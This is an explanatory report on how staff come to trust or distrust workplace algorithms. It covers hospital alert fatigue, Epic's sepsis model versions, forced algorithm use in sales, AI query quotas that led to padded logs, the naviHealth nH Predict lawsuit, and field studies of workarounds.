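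This is good evidence that professionals can work with many false alarms without ignoring the true ones. However, the controllers had an advantage over the nurses because they were already watching the radar display and could check an alert at a glance, and more than half of the alerts were true. A controller who acts before an alert is also not responding to it, so the study may mostly show that controllers were good at their job without the alerts. False alarms can also be much more common elsewhere in air traffic control. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts at en route facilities were nuisance alerts, as were 91 per cent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. The study of how controllers responded to conflict alerts does not show how they treat those altitude warnings.

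### Losing trust and regaining it

In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992), Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which a pump sometimes developed a fault. Participants' trust fell when faults occurred and recovered only gradually. In Lee and Moray's model, trust depends partly on the system's current performance and partly on the person's previous level of trust, so a fault still affects trust after the system is working properly again.

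Trust also recovered slowly in the Berlin experiments, over about 20 consecutive correct diagnoses. If one alert in seven is right, a nurse on the ward will rarely see even three correct alerts in a row, let alone 20.

How staff respond to alerts also determines what they learn about the software. Colin usually finds out whether an alert was right when he pages the doctor, but Ruth may never find out when she clicks "no action" without going to the bed. If the software improved, Colin would have a chance to notice, but Ruth's opinion of it would stay the same. This is one reason to think compulsory use might cure unfounded distrust, provided staff follow up on alerts instead of just clicking through them.

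People can also abandon a system that is better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), using forecasting tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Those who had seen the model forecast and make errors were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

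Those participants were wrong because they compared the model with perfection rather than with the forecaster they chose. But they had to choose between the two, whereas a nurse can use an alert together with her own judgement. She only needs to think that the software sometimes points to a patient she would have missed, not that it is better than she is.

Inconsistent answers, as well as outright errors, can make people lose trust in AI. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026), 22 people checked statistical claims in an article with several AI and manual tools. Their trust in the AI grew when different tools agreed and fell when the AI's outputs were inconsistent. The study is small and exploratory, but the reaction is sensible because two contradictory answers cannot both be right.

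### When is distrust a mistake?

Ruth is correct that most alerts are false, but whether she should dismiss them without looking depends on how long a visit takes and how much harm it might prevent. If a visit takes ten minutes, answering all 114 alerts takes 19 hours and finds 16 deteriorating patients, or about 71 minutes for each. A nurse who visited patients at random would need about 50 visits, or more than eight hours, to find one, because only 2 per cent of patients are deteriorating. Among patients with an alert, the figure is 14 per cent, so an alert can easily justify a ten-minute visit even though six out of seven are false.

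But the calculation assumes that nobody had noticed those 16 patients. If the nurses already knew that 12 of them were getting worse, they would learn of only four more from the alerts, and finding each one would take over four hours. Ruth's habit would then be easier to defend, especially if she spent the time on patients she had reason to worry about. To judge whether distrust is justified, one has to know what staff would have found without the system and what else they could have done with the time, as well as the positive predictive value.

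A hospital group in New Jersey provides some evidence that acting on an imperfect score can help patients. It linked the Epic Deterioration Index, a score much like the one on the invented ward, to automatic calls to the rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports an 18 per cent reduction in mortality. The summary by Cheng (2026), *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes this as an association and adds that the team was activated more often. Other changes at the hospitals may explain some of the fall in deaths. But if the automatic calls did cause it, dismissing such alerts without looking at them could harm patients.

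### What do override rates show?

Clinicians override most alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts warning that two medicines may interact badly. The pooled override rate was 79.8 per cent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covers hospital pop-up alerts more broadly and cites rates as high as 96 per cent for alerts being ignored. It also cites a large health system where 53,106 inpatient alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is about five seconds per alert, which is hardly enough time to read one and check the chart.

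*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) cautions against the common practice of treating these figures as a measure of alert fatigue, meaning that staff have stopped paying attention. An override may also reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. A summary by Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3 per cent) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90 per cent of the alerts, and reviewers judged most of their responses appropriate.

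Other alerts are badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists one that reminds doctors to verify a patient's home medicines. It goes off if the doctor opens the form before the pharmacist has finished their part. Another, about suicidal thoughts, appears when the patient's general problem list includes a diagnosis such as depression, whatever the reason for the admission. A nurse who has dismissed that alert for 20 patients with broken hips has correctly learned that it is often irrelevant.

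Doctors also accept many alerts when the content is useful. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might affect how they process a common type of painkiller. Doctors accepted 63 per cent of the warnings overall. They accepted only 40 per cent when the patient had a record of having taken such a drug, compared with about 96 per cent for other patients. They may sometimes have been wrong to assume that a drug was safe because the patient had taken it before, but doctors who had simply stopped reading the alerts would not have produced so large a difference.

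Even so, some overrides are dangerous. In the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent across studies. The most common reasons clinicians entered, such as "Will monitor", did little to explain why they had dismissed the alert. Only five of the 44 studies examined patient outcomes.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model's history shows how staff can come to distrust a tool for good reason, and how hard it is to keep that judgment up to date.

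Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The standard measure in such tests, the AUROC, is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not, so random scores would give 50 per cent. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports 63 per cent, compared with 76 to 83 per cent on Epic's own fact sheet.

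Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, and in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called them imprecise. The tool's first version also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an alert that depends on those prescriptions may only repeat what the doctor already thinks.

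In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which is a different type of model that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained second version at Mass General Brigham. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local adjustment at three hospitals around Boston.

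| Test | Hospital visits | Sensitivity | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 60% | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Second version, Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 60% | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Second version, Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 82% | 0.89 | 11% |
| Second version, Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 62% | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The second version is better. For patients it flagged correctly, the median alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before doctors ordered the first test or drug that suggested they suspected sepsis, so some of its alerts gave doctors new information. But only about 3 per cent of hospital visits involved sepsis, so most alerts are still false, for the same reason as on the invented ward.

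These percentages also make the software look more accurate than it seems to nurses, because they count each hospital stay once. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether a high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. By that count the positive predictive value was about 4 per cent, or 24 false alerts for every true one. In the four health systems, staff would have had to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case arising in the next 12 hours. A manager reading the table above and a nurse receiving the alerts could disagree in good faith about how often the system is wrong.

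They could also disagree about which alerts are false. At Mass General Brigham, 2.9 per cent of visits involved sepsis under the definition most common in research, but only 1.2 per cent did under one based on the US standard for hospital quality reporting. Using the second definition lowered the positive predictive value from 11.4 to 6.8 per cent.

### When the tool changes

At the four health systems, the second version replaced the first as the source of alerts, and nothing else about the workflow changed. Staff had the same alerts to answer, but roughly twice as many of the flagged patients had sepsis, so the level of distrust that suited the first version was now too high.

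A nurse might not notice that alerts have become more accurate even if she checked every one. If the share of correct alerts rises from one in ten to two in ten, her next 20 alerts should identify four sick patients on average instead of two. But by chance, about one nurse in five will still find two or fewer, which is no better than the old average. A nurse who dismisses alerts without checking them will learn even less about whether they have improved.

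Staff may also be unable to apply what they learn at one hospital to another. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first. Scores also mean different things at different hospitals. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed to act on scores of 14 or more, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use a threshold of 37. A doctor who moved from Emory to Michigan and ignored a score of 25 could miss patients who needed treatment.

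Published evidence goes out of date in the same way. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65. Epic replied that the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models. That objection is fair for hospitals that have switched to a newer version. But a manager who used the 2026 results to reassure staff at a hospital still running the first version would encourage too much trust.

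Chatbots change even faster. The two trials that gave doctors faulty ChatGPT advice used different versions of it. A new version can be better on average and still get questions wrong that the old one handled well, and that an experienced user has stopped checking. On the ward, Agnes is more vulnerable to an update than Ruth, because Agnes has learned which kinds of patient the software judges well and an overnight update could make that knowledge wrong. Ruth has a low opinion of the software as a whole, which may stay roughly right.

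## What changes when using the tool is compulsory?

If the ward's software were optional, Ruth would switch it off, managers would see usage fall, and somebody would ask her why. Low usage doesn't always mean distrust, since a nurse may also leave a tool alone because she is busy or never learned to use it. But the hospital requires an answer to every alert, so Ruth's distrust shows only in which button she clicks, how fast she clicks it, and which reason she picks from the menu. To notice it, managers have to examine how people use the tool, which is much more work than counting how many do.

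An employer might reasonably accept that loss of information if the distrust was unfounded and using the tool would cure it. The best evidence that use can cure unfounded distrust comes from a sales department in China.

### Three weeks of forced use

*How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* (Cao, Hu, Sun and Zhang) studies a large online education company whose sales staff booked trial lessons for prospective customers. Staff could choose a teacher from a list or let an algorithm choose one. The algorithm saved effort, but staff used it for only about one booking in five, and often for people who were unlikely to buy.

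This habit makes a good algorithm look bad. Suppose, with invented figures, that a salesperson has 50 good leads and 50 poor ones, and that 20 per cent of the good leads and 5 per cent of the poor ones will buy, whether she or the algorithm picks the teacher. She gives 20 poor leads to the algorithm and picks teachers for the other 80 herself. On average, one of the algorithm's 20 leads buys (5 per cent), compared with 11.5 of her 80 (14 per cent). The algorithm seems about a third as good as she is, although the two are equally good. In Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, Sun calls this a vicious cycle, in which staff expect little of the algorithm and so give it only unimportant leads, and the poor results then confirm their expectations.

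The company broke the cycle by temporarily taking away some salespeople's choice of how to book teachers. According to Cao, Hu and colleagues' *Appendices for “How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption”*, for three weeks from 30 May 2019, 59 salespeople saw no list of teachers, only a button that let the algorithm book one. Another 53 had to book by hand, and 59 could still do either. Everyone could choose again afterwards.

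Over the following month, the people who had been forced to use the algorithm used it 15.8 percentage points more than they otherwise would have, judging by the group that had always been free to choose. They had started at about 21 per cent of bookings, so this took them to roughly 37 per cent. They also used it more for good leads. The researchers had not expected any of this. According to CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, they had only wanted a fair test of the algorithm, which they could not get while staff chose which leads it handled.

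Cao and her colleagues argue that staff learned something and did not simply get used to pressing the button. The people whose sales rate rose most during the three weeks used the algorithm most afterwards, which habit alone would not explain.

Forced use seems to have corrected a bias across the group, but what individual salespeople learned may not have been very accurate. The average sales rate rose by about 1.6 points in both the forced group and the free-choice group, so the algorithm was probably not the main reason. Each person in the forced group also made only about 70 bookings in the three weeks, so much of the difference between salespeople's results was luck. Some probably credited the algorithm for a good month or blamed it for a bad one.

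The appendices also complicate the vicious-cycle explanation. Before the experiment, how well a person's algorithmic bookings had turned out made no measurable difference to how much they used the algorithm later. Staff may have been learning nothing from their poor leads, rather than learning the wrong lesson. Either way, letting them use the tool as they liked did not correct their opinion of it.

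This is a strong case for compulsion, but only under the conditions of the experiment. The algorithm was about as good as the staff. After adjustment, the sales rate was 0.3 points higher in the forced group than in the free-choice group, with a plausible range from 0.7 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The distrust was therefore unfounded, and experience could overcome it. If the tool had lost sales, three weeks of forced use would presumably have taught people, rightly, to avoid it.

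The remedy was also only partly effective, as staff still booked nearly two-thirds of their leads by hand a month later. Individual responses ranged from a rise of 85 points to a fall of 42. Cao herself warns that resistance may increase if employees feel pressured and do not know why. The Imperial article's headline tells business leaders to force employees to use AI, which goes well beyond what a three-week trial of one sound tool can support.

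### A quota of 200 queries a month

Many employers have chosen a cruder form of compulsion. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *When Less Is More* that firms increasingly track how much their staff use AI, include it in performance reviews and sometimes set a minimum. Technology workers call inflating one's figures "tokenmaxxing", after the tokens, or fragments of text, that AI models process. Voluntary use is often low, which is a real problem for employers. CUHK Business School cites a 2026 survey by the software company WalkMe in which more than half of white-collar employees abandoned their AI tools and went back to manual work. WalkMe sells help with this problem, so its figure should be treated with some caution.

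Gong and her colleagues studied a Chinese medical-device firm that gave about 5,000 non-production staff access to an AI assistant on 1 March 2025. The assistant could search the firm's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could apparently prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60, but by the end of the month only 14.8 per cent of staff had tried it. The researchers attribute this mainly to inertia, so the case is about reluctance in general, not specifically distrust.

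On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of these staff to send at least 200 queries a month. According to *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), anyone who sent fewer than 180 would get a formal warning the first time. Repeated failure brought a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

The order got people to try the assistant. By the end of April 46 per cent of staff had used it, and by the end of June 59 per cent had. Some of them would probably have tried the month-old tool anyway, but 31 per cent of all staff used it for the first time in April alone, so the quota very likely caused most of the uptake. Two in five staff had still never sent a query after three months under threat of a fine.

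The way people met the quota was less encouraging. In months when they used the assistant at all, 12 per cent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent sent no more than 220. Each working day early in the month accounted for about 3 per cent of the month's queries, compared with 7 to 8 per cent for each of the last few days. This pattern suggests that people sent some queries to reach the quota rather than because their work required them.

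The researchers could also read the queries, and found that 31 per cent were personal, off-task or word-for-word repeats of a query the same person had made that month. This probably underestimates how many queries were made only to meet the quota. A few repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, but the method counts a filler question as genuine if it is about work and differs by one word from the last one. The researchers also could not tell whether anyone read the answers. Still, more than two-thirds of the queries were new and related to work, so the quota did not produce only filler.

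The firm's own logs contained evidence of the padding, but headquarters did not look at it. Headquarters lowered the quota to 100 in July because branches complained that 200 took too much time.

#### What happened when the quota fell

Headquarters announced the lower quota in a memo, not a formal notice, and the branches took it differently. Nineteen of the 42 branches in the analysis switched in July and eight more switched later in the year. The other 15 kept enforcing 200 until at least December. This muddle gave the researchers a comparison group:

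effect of the lower quota = change in branches that switched − change over the same months in branches still at 200

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected the whole firm, such as a seasonal rise in demand or growing familiarity with AI.

| Monthly outcome per person | Estimated effect of cutting the quota from 200 to 100 |
|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (about 30%) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
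| New, work-related queries | −2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Sales, for sales staff only | +7% |

(The fall in queries is much smaller than 100 because the average includes the many people who sent few queries or none.)

About 90 per cent of the queries that disappeared were therefore padding. Padding made up 18 per cent of the remaining queries, and people now clustered at 100 queries instead of 200. But 25 per cent of active users made more than 110 queries, whereas only 5 per cent had made more than 220 under the old quota. More users than before seem to have stopped because they had no more questions, not because they had reached the quota.

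The comparison is fairly convincing for the queries, because queries and sales had been moving in parallel in the two sets of branches before the change. A lasting difference in management is therefore unlikely to explain why the two sets diverged afterwards. Still, the branches that switched acted promptly on a memo, so they may be better run in other ways, and they had used the assistant somewhat more to begin with.

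The rise in sales is less certain. The researchers had sales figures for only eight branches, and the plausible range runs from about 1 to 13 per cent. Time saved is also unlikely to explain an effect of this size easily. Even if each padding query took five minutes, sending 26 fewer would free just over two hours a month, or a little more than 1 per cent of working time. Those hours may have been unusually valuable, because much of the padding came at the end of the month, when sales staff may have had deals to close. Gong and her colleagues cannot tell which of these explanations is right, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

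Every branch also had a quota throughout, so the study compares a high quota with a lower one, and the 7 per cent does not measure the gain from abolishing compulsion. The study cannot show what would have happened with no quota, or whether people who first tried the assistant because of the quota would have continued without it.

### When pretending changes the work

Padding a quota wastes time, and it may do more harm if managers believe the figures. *Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sales organisation where staff who did not want an algorithmic technology pretended to go along with it, and so helped to bring about the change they were trying to avoid.

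Pachidi's doctoral thesis, *Crunching the numbers* (2016), follows the corporate sales department of a telecommunications company as the company introduced analytics, meaning predictions drawn from large sets of customer data. The sales staff, who relied on personal contact and long relationships with their customers, complied for show while trying to go on working as before. Meanwhile, the analytics specialists presented the technology's good side to everyone else. The staff's apparent compliance made the specialists' claims more credible, and those claims gave the staff more reason to keep up appearances. In the end, the company based its sales work on model predictions instead of knowledge gained from personal contact.

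This qualitative study covers one department, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does identify a harm of token use that query logs would miss. Staff who use a tool only for show leave a record of success instead of an objection. On the ward, for example, the hospital could cite three nurses who answer 100 per cent of their alerts as proof that the software works, and then cut the routine bedside rounds, even though Ruth, one of the three, never believed an alert.

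### A target tied to a prediction

A quota leaves staff free to ignore what the tool tells them. The dispute over naviHealth, an American company that manages care after patients leave hospital, concerns a target that alledgedly denied staff that freedom. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. It renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

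naviHealth's nH Predict algorithm estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing them with a database of six million others. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news organisation STAT investigated it in 2023, in articles collected on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. In one case, the algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, aged 85 and recovering from a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, followed the prediction closely and stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

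That was in 2019, under earlier owners. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) recounts STAT's later reporting that internal documents set staff a target for 2023 of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

For a single stay of 16.6 days, 1 per cent is about four hours. Nobody could manage discharges that precisely, so the target presumably applied to a total or an average over many patients. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients with predicted stays totalling 800 days, which she may exceed by eight days. If one patient needs an extra week, nearly the whole allowance is gone, and someone else has to leave early to offset any other long stay. She could formally approve any one extension, but might not be able to approve all the extensions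 she thought justified.

UnitedHealth disputes that the nH Predict algorithm decides anything. Its lawyers state in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve coverage, but only doctors employed as medical directors can deny it. They say the doctors do so case by case without relying on the algorithm, and that coordinators use its predictions to plan for discharge and to help decide when to review a patient's need for care.

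Both accounts could be partly true. At each review, a coordinator either authorises a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director. A target for length of stay could lead coordinators to refer more cases, and sooner, even if the doctors judged every case independently. With about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, the choice of which cases to refer matters a good deal. A rule that only doctors may deny care would not remove the pressure on coordinators to refer.

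The families of patients who lost coverage sued in November 2023, and the court has not yet ruled on whether their central allegation is true. The judge dismissed most of their claims but allowed two contract claims to proceed, which concern whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. These records could show whether staff were penalised for departing from the prediction. Under the current timetable, set out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action status, and the case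 should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit allege that about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and that about 90 per cent of the denials they appealed were overturned. Those patients probably had unusually strong cases, so their success is weak evidence about the other 99.8 per cent. Some people have wrongly presented the widely repeated 90 per cent figure as the algorithm's "error rate". The low appeal rate suggests that the insurer would rarely have learned of its mistakes through appeals.

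### Why the two field studies differ

Staff at the education company learned to value an algorithm by being forced to use it, while the medical-device firm's quota led staff to pad the usage logs. The evidence doesn't suggest that the results differed because the first tool was good and the second bad. The medical-device firm's assistant saved time on real tasks, and sales staff tended to sell more in months when they sent more work-related queries. That correlation may have other causes, but nothing suggests that the assistant was useless.

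The tools differed in how well they fitted the work. Every salesperson at the education company booked several trial lessons a day, and the algorithm did that job about as well as they did. The assistant was for everyone from engineers to administrators, and there is no reason to think that each of them had 200 questions a month worth asking it, however good it was.

| | Cao and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
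|---|---|---|
| What staff had to do | Let the algorithm make every booking | Send 200 queries a month, later 100 in most branches |
| How long it lasted | Three weeks | Nine months or more |
| Could staff comply without using the tool for work? | Hardly, since each booking was for a real lead | Yes, by repeating queries or asking about other things |
| What staff could learn from | Whether the lead bought | Whether the answer seemed useful |

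What the employer measured probably mattered most. At the education company, the algorithm was part of the job itself, so to meet the requirement staff had to give it real leads, including good ones, and then see who bought. The quota, by contrast, counted queries, which people could produce without doing any work. Someone who asks the same question 40 times on the last day of the month doesn't learn whether the assistant is any good.

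The difference in duration also affected what each company could learn about its staff's opinions of the tool. When the three weeks ended, staff could choose again, and the company could see from their choices what they had concluded. At the medical-device firm the quota never ended, so a person who had come to value the assistant and a person who still thought it a waste of time could both send exactly 200 queries.

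Neither study tested a tool that staff were right to distrust, which is the hardest case for a mandate. The education company's method would have been a fair way to find out whether the distrust was justified. The ward could try something similar. For three weeks, it could give the nurses time to visit every patient with an alert and record which visits they learned something new from. The nurses could then decide whether to keep responding to the alerts. If Ruth still ignored them after the trial, the hospital would have good reason to ask what was wrong with the software.

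## How do staff check the tool and keep their own process running?

Agnes visits each patient before answering an alert and keeps her own ranked list on paper, but the hospital's figures show neither. Researchers observing workplaces have seen staff do much the same. They have also seen people make up their minds before opening a tool, enter false information to get the answer they want, and smooth over a tool's output before passing it on. However, staff often have reasons other than distrust for these habits, and surveys suggest that many people who use AI at work sometimes don't check it at all.

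### Five field studies

Two of the main studies concern software without AI. *Paper Persistence and Computer-based Workarounds with the Electronic Health Record* (Saleem, Flanagan and colleagues, 2011) follows up a 2009 study of the paper that hospital staff kept alongside their electronic records. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examines the scanners that nurses use to match a medicine to the patient's wristband.

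The other three concern AI. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI*, observed radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. Elish and Watkins's *Repairing Innovation* (2020), which PS News (2023) calls a two-year study, describes how nurses at Duke University's hospital worked with Sepsis Watch, a system that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A statistical model scores each case from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

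| Study | Tool | AI? | How the researchers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saleem and colleagues | Electronic health record with automatic reminders | No | Interviewed 20 staff at one veterans' hospital (2009), then observed 54 staff at two others (2011) |
| Koppel and colleagues | Barcode scanners for medicines | No | Watched nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff at five, and analysed a month of override logs from four |
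| Lebovitz and colleagues | Image analysis in three radiology departments | Yes | Observed 40 radiologists for over 500 hours across ten months, with 33 interviews |
| Elish and Watkins | Sepsis Watch | Yes | Studied how one health system brought the tool into use |
| Kawakami and colleagues | Child-welfare risk score | Yes | Spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing 13 hotline staff |

The pressure to go along with the tool varied. A hotline supervisor who wanted to drop a case scoring 18 or more had to enter an override and explain it in writing, but the radiologists could look at the AI's result and disregard it.

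### Deciding before opening the tool

All the radiologists made their own diagnosis before they clicked to see the AI's. For a lung scan, they scrolled through the images in five-millimetre slices, went through them again in one-millimetre slices, and adjusted the contrast to tell a blood vessel from a nodule, a small lump that may be cancer.

A usage log would count all 40 as users because everyone clicked, but Lebovitz and colleagues found that only the lung specialists regularly took the result into account. The radiologists who read breast and children's images mostly ignored it.

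When radiologists decide before looking at the AI's result, the AI can't influence their reading, but it can't speed it up either. Whether this counts as a parallel workflow depends on what the hospital wanted. If it bought the AI as a second opinion, the lung specialists were using it as intended. If it expected the AI to shorten the first reading, they were doing work that the hospital thought it had automated.

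Hotline staff made a game of guessing the model's score. They would research a family's history and then, in one screener's words, "gamble on what this score's gonna be" before running the model. Through the game, they learned to predict the score fairly well. Guessing first also gave them a chance to notice a surprising score, which is harder for someone who sees the score before reading the file.

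People who form an opinion before seeing the score do not always stick to it. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched this screener switch from closing a case to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score. The score was not high enough to make an investigation mandatory, but the screener said, "I have to recommend it". This is a good reason to watch people work as well as interview them.

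### Going back to the source

Staff can check the tool more thoroughly by working out the answer again from the information behind it. At the hotline, staff compared the score with the family's records and with what callers had told them. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records wrongly included the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. With no other sign of immediate danger, staff overrode the score.

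Staff also tested how much one relative affected the score by running the model without that person and then with them. If the score is 9 without the father and 17 with him, the worker knows that his record raises it, but not whether he is a danger to the child. To judge that, they still need to know whether he lives with the family or ever visits.

These experiments sometimes made staff trust the tool less. One supervisor ran the same case more than once and saw the score fall from 14 to 7, although the inputs appeared unchanged. Something the supervisor could not see, such as an update to a linked record, may have caused the drop, but to the supervisor the tool looked inconsistent.

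People check AI-written text in similar ways when they can reach the underlying data. In a fact-checking study by Nguyen-Truong and colleagues, some people asked the AI first and confirmed its answer by hand, some started by hand and used the AI as a supplement, and some did both in parallel. They checked the AI's conclusions mainly against charts of the data. Nobody's job depended on the result and participants could use whichever tools they liked, so the study shows what people do when checking is easy and allowed.

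Checking is harder when staff cannot see where the AI's content came from. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) asked 15 researchers to think aloud as they used AI to search and summarise scientific literature. The AI's confident tone made it difficult to tell which statements most needed checking, and participants struggled to trace some of the content to its source. They developed ways to compensate, but the AI often added to their mental work instead of reducing it. The participants were mostly doctoral students and other academics, who are trained to trace claims to a source, so a salesperson with the same summary and ten minutes before a meeting would probably check less.

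### Asking a colleague

The hotline's official procedure assigns one screener and one supervisor to each case. In practice, staff sit in an open office and talk over puzzling scores with whoever is near. For example, one supervisor described staff telling each other, "this score is saying it's a 19, but we don't really see anything". Someone reading the case file later would probably not learn that a third person had helped to decide.

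Staff also learned about the model mainly from colleagues. The county publishes documentation online, but it deliberately told its staff little about how the model worked because it feared they would manipulate the inputs. Most staff could recall only basic training in how to run and view the score. One screener asked the visiting researcher what information the model used.

When hospitals make a second opinion compulsory, staff can treat it as a formality. Many hospitals require a second nurse to confirm the name, dose and patient before a colleague gives a high-risk medicine. Koppel and colleagues found that the second nurse sometimes confirmed without looking at the medicine. The hospital would still have a record of a completed double check, whereas a real discussion between two hotline workers would leave no record.

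### Keeping paper and spreadsheets

In the 2009 interviews at the veterans' hospital, Saleem and his colleagues found 125 instances of staff using paper although the hospital had a complete electronic system. According to Health Imaging's *Study*, staff most often said that paper was efficient and easy to use. They also used it as a reminder and to alert colleagues to something new.

Trust was one of the 11 kinds of reason the researchers identified. American Medical News' *EHR design flaws causing doctors to revert to paper* (2013) explains that users believed paper provides "proof". They wanted evidence that something had happened, which is different from doubting a recommendation. Trust was not among the reasons for the workarounds that researchers saw in the 2011 study. A third study, reported by American Medical News, observed 120 staff at 11 practices, and again the most consistent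 reasons were efficiency, memory and making others aware of information.

Some private records do what the software cannot. At one of the veterans' clinics, a health technician kept a "Clinical Reminder Sweep Notebook" of patients who were due for a test. The electronic record showed reminders for only one patient at a time, but the technician could look across all of them in the notebook. It listed each patient's phone number and every call made to remind them to return a sample. At another clinic, a doctor and a physician assistant shared a spreadsheet of patients who had had a colonoscopy outside the veterans' system, with the date, place and result.

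Specialists also keep their own records outside the official system. Fierce Healthcare's *Paper and pen 'workarounds' can better EHR use in some cases* describes spreadsheets that clinics used to track patients waiting for a consultation. The underlying study, *Paper persistence workarounds and communication breakdowns*, combined observation with interviews of 16 staff across 12 clinics. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a doctor says he writes keywords on paper during his rounds so he can think before entering them. Another motive for using paper was to keep eye contact with patients.

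None of this software was AI, and distrust could matter more when a tool produces assessments instead of storing facts. But the practical reasons would also apply to AI. Agnes's alerts arrive one patient at a time, and at the start of a shift she needs to know which patients to see first, so she might want a list even if the alerts were perfect.

### Changing what goes in

Staff can also adjust the information they enter until the tool gives an acceptable answer. This isn't verification, because the person has usually decided already and wants a result that matches their decision or lets them proceed.

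Since 2018 the hotline's model has used the type of allegation, which the screener picks from a list. One participant who knew this tried not "to go super crazy on allegations" if they thought it would raise the score unfairly. Choosing a type involves some judgement, so this could range from sensible restraint to omitting something important. Staff had limited scope to influence the score this way, because the model drew mostly on saved records that they could not change much without making the documentation less accurate.

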